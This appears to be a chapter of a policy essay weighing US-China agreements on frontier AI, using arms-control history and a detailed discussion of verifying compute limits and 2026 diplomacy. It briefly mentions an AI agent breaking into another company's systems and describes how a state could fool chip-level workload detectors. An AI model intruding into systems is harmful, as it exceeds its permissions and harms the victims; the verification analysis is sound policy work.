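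American officials also felt little urgency, because many expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Eighteen years to a test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. In 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, they agreed on a hotline and on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

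McGuire attributes the breakthrough to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and says US-Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before it. He is right that the important limits came after the crisis, but he overlooks the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. In that treaty, both countries agreed to keep military bases and nuclear explosions off a continent neither planned to fight over, and to let other parties inspect their stations there.

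Cooper's sentence is therefore true, but it makes disasters seem more likely to produce agreements than they are. Hiroshima led to a few months of ambitious diplomacy and then to an arms race. A later crisis in which no nuclear weapon was used did more to produce an agreement than the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had. If governments wait for an AI catastrophe before they act, one may happen and still not lead to an agreement.

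The Baruch Plan is also a problem for Cooper's argument. It came after Hiroshima but early in the arms race, when only one country had nuclear weapons, and its authors foresaw what was coming. Even so, acting early was not enough to get a comprehensive agreement.

The test ban succeeded partly because it left out underground tests. Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections for those. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets offered three at most. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's territory, so banning them required little trust. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

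### Limits that did come early

Cooper's proposal has precedents. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit a weapon before anyone used it widely, with mixed results. In 1899 a group of states that included Germany promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The diplomats had foreseen the danger of gas but not how it would be delivered. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany could argue that cylinders were not projectiles.

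The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did better. It bans its parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, and no country is known to have done so. It also began as something like a compact, a non-binding resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in October 1963, asking all countries not to put such weapons in orbit. Both superpowers supported the resolution, and they made the ban legally binding just over three years later. Andy Burnham could cite this as a case where a political text prepared the way for a treaty.

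The treaty is narrow, though. Nuclear missiles may fly through space to a target, and countries may put conventional weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down. The US government decided that this did not break the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit.

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs, but no army had used them on a large scale. Governments negotiated the ban under the same convention in which Russia has blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the convention's consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. The ban covers only weapons designed to blind, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances or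 disable sensors, even though these can blind someone by accident.

In each case governments gave up something they could easily do without. Missiles on the ground are cheaper and easier to control than bombs in orbit, and a soldier who can shoot an enemy does not need to blind him. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues more generally that history offers no clear case of great powers holding back a potent military technology that they could not easily replace. This is the most serious historical objection to an early agreement on frontier AI, because neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious substitute for its best models.

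### What a promise without inspection can do

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspectors. Most arms control agreements outside the nuclear field also lack them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification, one on chemical weapons and the other, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe.

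Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for such weapons in a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

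American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

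The convention still gave governments a reason to outlaw private work on biological weapons, and it made such weapons so disreputable that even the Soviet Union had to deny having them. After 1991, other governments could demand that Russia keep an existing promise without negotiating a new one. But the convention could not assure any government that its rival was complying, and a government that feared a rival's programme had good reason to keep its own ability to make the weapons.

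A compact on AI that relied on promises alone would have the same weakness. A secret AI project might be even easier to mistake for legitimate work than Biopreparat was. But a country that lost control of an AI system might be the first to suffer, just as the people of Sverdlovsk were the first victims of their own government's cheating. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to keep some promises about safety even when nobody is checking, though they have much less reason to keep a promise that would leave them behind their rivals.

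Albertson (2026) expects the agreements on chemical and biological weapons to be the next to disappear unless supporters of arms control change course quickly. If those agreements disappear, negotiators will find it harder to argue that the major powers take such promises seriously.

### Do only equals sign?

McGuire's argument applies to agreements between rivals on technology they consider vital. He says no trailing country has agreed to limit its development of such a technology before concluding that it had lost the race, and no leader has agreed to give up its overall advantage.

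#### The nuclear record

Several nuclear treaties fit the parity argument well. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same limit on missile launchers and bombers for the United States and the Soviet Union. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Nuclear weapons suit equal limits because extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. Russia could equal the United States in nuclear weapons, though not in other respects, with an economy about a tenth the size.

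SALT I fits this pattern less well. In 1972 it froze land-based launchers at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. McGuire argues that the two countries were still equal overall, because the United States could put more warheads on each missile and SALT I did not limit warheads. That description is fair, but it also means that negotiators can partly create equality by choosing what to count.

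A treaty with equal limits can also favor one side. McGuire lists the START treaty of 1991 among the agreements between equals. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of those talks, argues that despite appearances the treaty was a triumph for the American idea of strategic stability over the Soviet one, and helped prepare the way for American military primacy.

The test ban is the hardest case for McGuire's argument. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban would prolong American technological superiority. The Soviet Union signed anyway, while it was still trying to catch up. McGuire answers that the ban put identical limits on both countries after both had tested a great deal. But the two countries were still unequal in strength, and the Soviet Union could accept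 the limits because it could keep improving its weapons through underground tests and building more of them, as it did until it caught up.

McGuire acknowledges one unequal nuclear treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. He explains that Mikhail Gorbachev had decided his country could not afford to keep racing, and he wants to bring Beijing to a similar conclusion. But McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists who have studied this history say arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Pressure that reminds Beijing of Gorbachev's concessions may make it less willing to sign.

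#### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best-known agreement in which rivals openly accepted unequal limits. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had all begun expensive battleship programmes. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
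| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. They believed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. With 70%, Japan would have faced an American fleet 43% larger than its own, which by that rule it could hope to beat, but with 60% it faced one 67% larger. The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

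Japan accepted a weaker fleet partly because it would still be fairly safe in its own waters. The United States also had to guard the Atlantic, and it would have had to send 472,500 tons of capital ships, 90% of its total, to the Pacific to be 50% stronger than Japan there. The treaty also stopped the United States from building new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, so an American fleet would probably have had to fight thousands of kilometres from its main base in Hawaii.

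Continuing the naval race would also have been worse for Japan. Its navy was using about a third of the national budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, knew that the United States could outbuild him. Tokyo had privately told its delegates that they could settle for 60% of American capital-ship tonnage. American codebreakers read the message, so the American negotiators knew how far they could push.

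France and Italy had other reasons. France disliked its low ratio but refused a limit on its submarines, which it considered more useful. Italy gained formal equality with France.

McGuire could say that Japan signed because it had concluded it would lose a building race, which would fit his rule. It is harder for him to explain why the stronger countries signed. Britain had the largest navy but accepted equality with the United States because it was in debt and could not win a race against American shipyards. The United States could have built the largest fleet, but it offered to scrap 30 capital ships, many still under construction, because Congress did not want to pay for the race. A country can therefore give up a lead it expects to gain if the lead would cost too much and the deal also stops its rivals.

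The limits lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936, and many Japanese officers had resented them throughout. But treaties with equal limits have not clearly lasted longer. New START expired in February 2026 after 15 years, and Albertson calls it a "hollow shell" for the last three, because Russia had suspended it in 2023. Countries also competed in areas the naval treaty did not limit. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more cruisers of the largest permitted size. A limit on one input to AI, such as compute, might similarly push developers to compete harder on another.

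#### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more unequal still. It recognises the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and bars every other party from having nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many of the others also wanted to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb, and some had American protection.

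Allison explains in *The National Insecurity of AI* that the two superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because each preferred two nuclear powers to many, although each would rather have been the only one. President Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, but there are nine today.

This treaty does not refute McGuire, because it put the two main rivals in the same privileged class. It offers Washington and Beijing a model for keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else, but China has promised developing countries more access to AI, and open-weight models have already spread. It would be a poor model for an agreement that placed one of the two powers above the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one lesson researchers have drawn from the Baruch Plan is that a country's rivals will not see a proposal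 as fair if it locks in that country's advantage.

### How much of this applies to AI

Nuclear parity worked because extra weapons eventually stopped being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which that would happen with AI. If a slightly better model always brings an advantage, two equal countries would each still want to get ahead, so equality would not make a cap on capability much easier to accept. This weakens the case for waiting until the two countries are equal, but it also makes any such cap harder to negotiate.

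Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that 1946 is a single case, which could have gone differently, so its details teach more than its outcome.

Researchers disagree about whether the methods of nuclear treaties suit AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, objects that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a treaty that would count models, but weaker against rules on conduct. Neither the 1963 hotline nor Kennedy and Khrushchev's agreement to stop nuclear testing in the air limited the number of weapons.

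Allison's best example for AI also concerns conduct. The United States developed electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation. It had an interest in the Soviet Union doing the same, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hit American cities. Laboratories in California and Hangzhou have a similar interest in each other's methods for containing AI agents, whichever country has the better models.

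Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments delay agreements on new technology because the technology changes fast, armies want to keep their options open and private companies are involved. It argues that these obstacles are real but often overstated, because armies adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it, which leaves time for an agreement to have an effect. This argument is persuasive for military use but less reassuring about loss of control, which could happen in a laboratory before any army adopts the system.

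Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later ones. Burnham's plan to put experts inside the laboratories would be one way to begin this. In China, Wu Riqiang of Renmin University draws a more modest lesson from the Cold War. According to the summary of Wu's *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, regular talks and openness about military modernisation helped the superpowers avoid miscalculation, and Beijing should learn from that experience.

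### Which claim survives

Cooper is right that governments should not wait for a catastrophe. They have agreed early before, on narrow limits that required them to give up little, and her argument holds for a similarly narrow agreement. It does not show that the United States and China would accept broad control over frontier AI in 2027, and the failure of 1946 suggests that they would not.

McGuire's parity argument holds for any limit that would settle who leads. China still hopes to catch the United States, so it is unlikely to accept a freeze that keeps it behind, and the United States is unlikely to accept a limit that lets China catch up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) starts from the same judgement about China. But the argument does not justify delaying limits that would not settle who leads. The superpowers signed the test ban, the Outer Space Treaty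 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

Both countries could adopt incident reporting, a working hotline and human control of nuclear weapons now while continuing to compete on AI. Testing before release would slow developers somewhat, but in both countries. Placing experts inside the laboratories would be harder to agree on, and if Britain proposes it, it should ask both countries to grant access on the same day. The Baruch Plan of 1946 asked the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, to accept inspection first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

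## Could anyone check that the parties comply?

How much checking an AI agreement needs depends on what the parties promise. Beijing can tell within minutes whether Washington answers a hotline, but it would need people or instruments inside an American company's data centres to know how large a model the company is training. The two powers have come closest to making the promises that need the least checking.

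### From hotlines to armies

Hotlines and regular talks need almost no verification, because each side knows whether the other turned up. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on the channel in September 2026, along with a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. A promise to report incidents is a little harder to check, since a government can keep quiet. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may go public, as Hugging Face did, and the other side can then ask why it wasn't told. An accident that never left the laboratory would stay hidden unless an employee revealed it.

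Testing a model before release requires access to it, but companies guard their models because anyone who copies the parameters has the product. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about a model without unrestricted access to it. Testers also need to know that the model they examined is the one the company then sells. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a company commits to a particular model and can then prove that each answer came from it. This would reveal whether a company had swapped models after the test, but not whether it had kept a more dangerous model for its own use.

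Checking limits on training, or on AI that improves itself, would require inspectors to look at chips, data centres and perhaps research code. Checking limits on military use, such as the understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on human control of major military decisions, would require the access that states guard most. A foreign inspector would have to watch a command system at work to confirm that an officer approves every strike, and the army could change the software the next day.

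### Checking a limit on large training runs

Suppose the parties ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American order, since revoked, required companies to report them. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, and a day has 86,400 seconds. A run at the limit therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

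or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw about 29 megawatts (MW). Inspectors would be looking for something the size of a factory.

#### Counting the chips

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's own chip factories would have to let inspectors in too.

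Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The run in the example needs one in every 700 of these chips, so a million missing chips would be enough for about 35 such runs at once, if someone could gather them.

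#### Declaring data centres and looking for hidden ones

Each party would then declare where its chips are, and the others would search for undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and is cooled by cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a whole installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

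The 29 MW site in the example is well above the limit for satellite detection. But a violator willing to wait could use 10,000 chips for 290 days instead, and a government could disguise the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one with 100,000 would be hard to conceal. Their 10 MW figure also rests on a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

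#### Going inside

On-site inspection is the most straightforward method and can be used now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inspectors could count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. But inspections require many people, and inspectors cannot be at every site all the time.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two cheaper supplements, inspection by video and a location check. In the location check, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Export officials do not yet use this check, but they could try it on chips sold abroad before any wider agreement depends on it.

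The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both powers, provides a precedent for surprise inspections. Inspectors may visit any site at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. However, Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever used this provision.

#### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector who has counted 29,000 chips still does not know whether they are training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions (inference). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to find out. Security features built into a chip could log its work, devices on the network cables could record the data that passes between chips, and power meters could show how hard the chips are running.

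Each of these would test the developer's declaration. A trusted computer would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results, while the sensors would show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. In the example, the developer has to account for 2.9 million chip-days at the site every 100 days. If the declared jobs add up to 2 million, inspectors should ask about the other 900,000.

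Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the simplest kind of sensor, a coil that measures the current a chip draws. He recorded 23.4 hours of a chip idling, training and running inference, and built a detector using only the recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. He then hid training among the declared inference 188 times. The detector caught every case, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

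That is an impressive result for such a cheap instrument, but the detector would be difficult to use at scale. With a separate detector on each of 29,000 chips, the same rate would mean about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals somehow. An operator could also cheat by secretly training a model while inspectors are recording the "permitted" work. The detector then learns to treat training as normal and may miss it later without any sign of trouble.

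Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the devices on and beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. A limit could still be checked today, but checking it would be disruptive. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause on training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is easy to confirm that a building has no power, but everyone who uses the services running there would lose them.

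A middle course is to let the chips run only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, says this is arguably easier to check than a ceiling on the size of training runs, but warns against relying on it alone. A rule against all training would also stop a hospital group from training a small model to read scans, and governments might accept much less certainty about compliance to avoid that.

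#### People who talk

Using whistleblowers, interviews and spies to check compliance would need little new technology. Scher suggests paying informants and offering asylum to their families. The American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this would work against a state is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme seventeen years after Moscow signed the ban on such weapons, but an AI agreement would need informants within months.

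### What happens as training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table uses the slowest rate, a factor of 3, and the same chips throughout.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
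|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.4 MW |

After one year, the run is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. At the sixtyfold rate, it would need fewer than 500 chips by then.

A limit fixed at 10²⁶ operations would also allow more capable models every year as training methods improve. In three years, a company could stay just below the limit and train a model that would take 27 times that much computing with today's methods. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and monitor far more data centres, including smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

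Existing proposals set very different limits on training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work for MIRI, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, a size that 290 chips could reach in 100 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The lower limit would take longer to become obsolete, because it leaves more room for progress before the runs it permits become dangerous. But it is much harder to check, because inspectors would have to track clusters of as few as 16 chips.

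#### Limits on research

Better methods let developers train models with less computing power, so the MIRI draft would restrict research as well. This might also hold back recursive self-improvement, but it would be very hard to verify. According to figures Scher cites, about half of the new methods behind two well-known open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and inspectors could not find every set of eight chips in the world.

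Researchers have to test their ideas on a larger scale, because many that work in small experiments fail in big ones. If all large clusters are inspected, inspectors can check the training code for methods they have not seen before. This would stop anyone who made a secret discovery from using it on the largest clusters, though it would not prevent the discovery itself. Inspectors could also work full time inside the laboratories, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 and as Andy Burnham's principle of independent verification seems to envisage.

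For now, perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a government would struggle to recruit many of the best without anybody noticing. Scher points out that this safeguard disappears once AI can do the research by itself, because a secret project would then need only chips. An agreement on self-improving AI would therefore be easiest to check before such AI exists.

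### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspections can reveal more than whether a government is complying. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, since an honest government could prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. Inspection has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side gains a dangerous military advantage. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides cannot make a deal, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

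Iraq is their most striking case. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security service that had hidden his weapons programmes. That service also protected him personally, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspections to protect himself, but the United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

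Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how weak it was. The naval treaties did without inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could see the hulls. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators limited what inspections for intermediate-range missiles would reveal. They agreed on a sensor at a factory gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other missile.

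#### Is AI more like the palaces or the factory gate?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies rely on each one. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but governments could accept inspectors because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Cyber weapons and most drones are also hard to tell from civilian technology, but they have many uses, and almost no agreements to limit such technologies have emerged. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this "dead zone" and expect attempts to control it to fail.

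They are probably right about military software. The model that plans a company's deliveries may also plan an army's, and an inspector could tell the difference only by reading data that no military would show. They suggest regulating how states use such technology instead of whether they have it. But other countries would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

Inspectors could also steal the AI models that the agreement covers, whereas missile inspectors could not carry a missile out of a Soviet factory. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so an inspector with full access to an unreleased model of similar size could leave with a copy.

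A limit on training runs is more promising because inspectors could check it by monitoring chips, electricity and buildings. For example, a coil around a power cable can measure electricity use while revealing far less than an examination of the model would. Software can also limit what inspectors learn, as the sensor at the factory gate does. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether the company broke a rule, if both sides were confident that nobody could fool the reviewer.

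Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would suspect an American-designed chip of reporting more than it should, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese sensor. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with American and Chinese authors, discuss how to do research on these tools that both countries could trust. They add that some of the tools are more developed than others and that public authorities and companies will have to help test them.

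So the trade-off looks manageable for commercial data centres and severe for military ones. But a training limit cannot exempt military sites, because one of them could hold all 29,000 chips. Inspectors who are not allowed inside could still use delivery records, power lines and satellite images to estimate how many chips had gone in. Barnett thinks such methods could address part of the problem. They would work best if the parties had tracked chips from the factory for some years before anyone had a reason to hide them.

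### Models that are already out

Inspectors cannot control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because a frontier model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train needs only a few to run. Even a developer that kept its model private could not prove it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

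Owners of a released model can also improve it with relatively little computing. The MIRI draft would prohibit further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations, an amount 29 chips could complete in 100 days. Several small clusters, each legal, might also share a larger training run over the internet. Internet providers could look for the traffic, but a competent cheat might disguise it.

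For open-weight models, the practical check is therefore the testing before release that Blaise Metreweli proposed.

### How good does detection have to be?

Optimists reply that no arms agreement has guaranteed that inspectors would catch every violation. Detection only has to be likely enough to deter cheating and early enough for the other parties to respond. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles, American officials signed even though they knew the Soviets could hide some violations.

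Several imperfect methods can also make detection likely when combined. Suppose chip records, satellites, whistleblowers and spies each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project within a year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a remote underground site with a small and loyal staff could evade all four.

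Coe and Vaynman have a formal model that shows when imperfect detection is enough. In the version where a country relies on its own intelligence, and leaving out a small discount for future gains, a deal holds if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left-hand side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

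Suppose a deal is worth 100, and a cheating programme costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. If success would bring a gain of 300, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 600, the chance has to be 50%. At 1,100, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating, because the cheat may succeed before anyone can react. Some people in Washington and Beijing think the leader in AI will gain a decisive advantage, so they would consider the gain from cheating very large.

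More frequent checks can make up for this. Suppose the parties check ten times as often, so that between checks a cheat has a 1% chance of succeeding and spends a tenth as much. Even with a gain of 1,100, a 10% chance of detection at each check would then be enough. This favours limits on large training runs, which last for weeks or months and so give inspectors repeated chances to find them. Frequent checks do not help much against a hidden group of people or AIs doing AI research, who might need only one good idea.

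In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. That holds for a limit both governments badly want, but one they want only moderately would require cheap, discreet tools that have yet to be built. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support that work. Amodo develops such tools and would benefit from government money. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot projects with AI security institutes. Britain could offer a data centre for one and invite American and Chinese engineers to install the sensors and then try to fool them, before either government agrees to any limit.

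## Would Washington and Beijing sign, and can anyone else move them?

Washington and Beijing would probably sign a short, non-binding text that repeats what they have already told each other about human control, testing and warnings of incidents. Neither seems ready to limit what its own companies build. Their talks on AI have grown from one failed meeting in 2024 into a regular dialogue, but nothing they have announced would require an American or Chinese laboratory to change how it works.

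### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Chinese side mainly wanted the United States to lift export controls. The two governments did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

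When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru that November, they did agree that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. Diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each government would have followed it anyway. That made the statement easy to agree on and explains why so little followed. Perry World House points out that neither government has turned it into a formal commitment.

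The talks restarted because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would share it only with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had a new reason to worry about American models, and Washington expected Chinese models to catch up.

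After Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, but his remarks as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) do not mention a protocol.

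Bessent then became the main American negotiator. He met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in September to discuss trade and AI, and called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. The delegations were better matched than in Geneva because economic officials led both, but AI was now on the same agenda as tariffs and soybeans.

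Xi came to Washington a few days later. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI) to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House did not define an incident. Both governments confirmed that they had also promised faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

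Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"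 for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That month's understanding on human control of major military decisions is similarly vague. Trump also told the other APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting.

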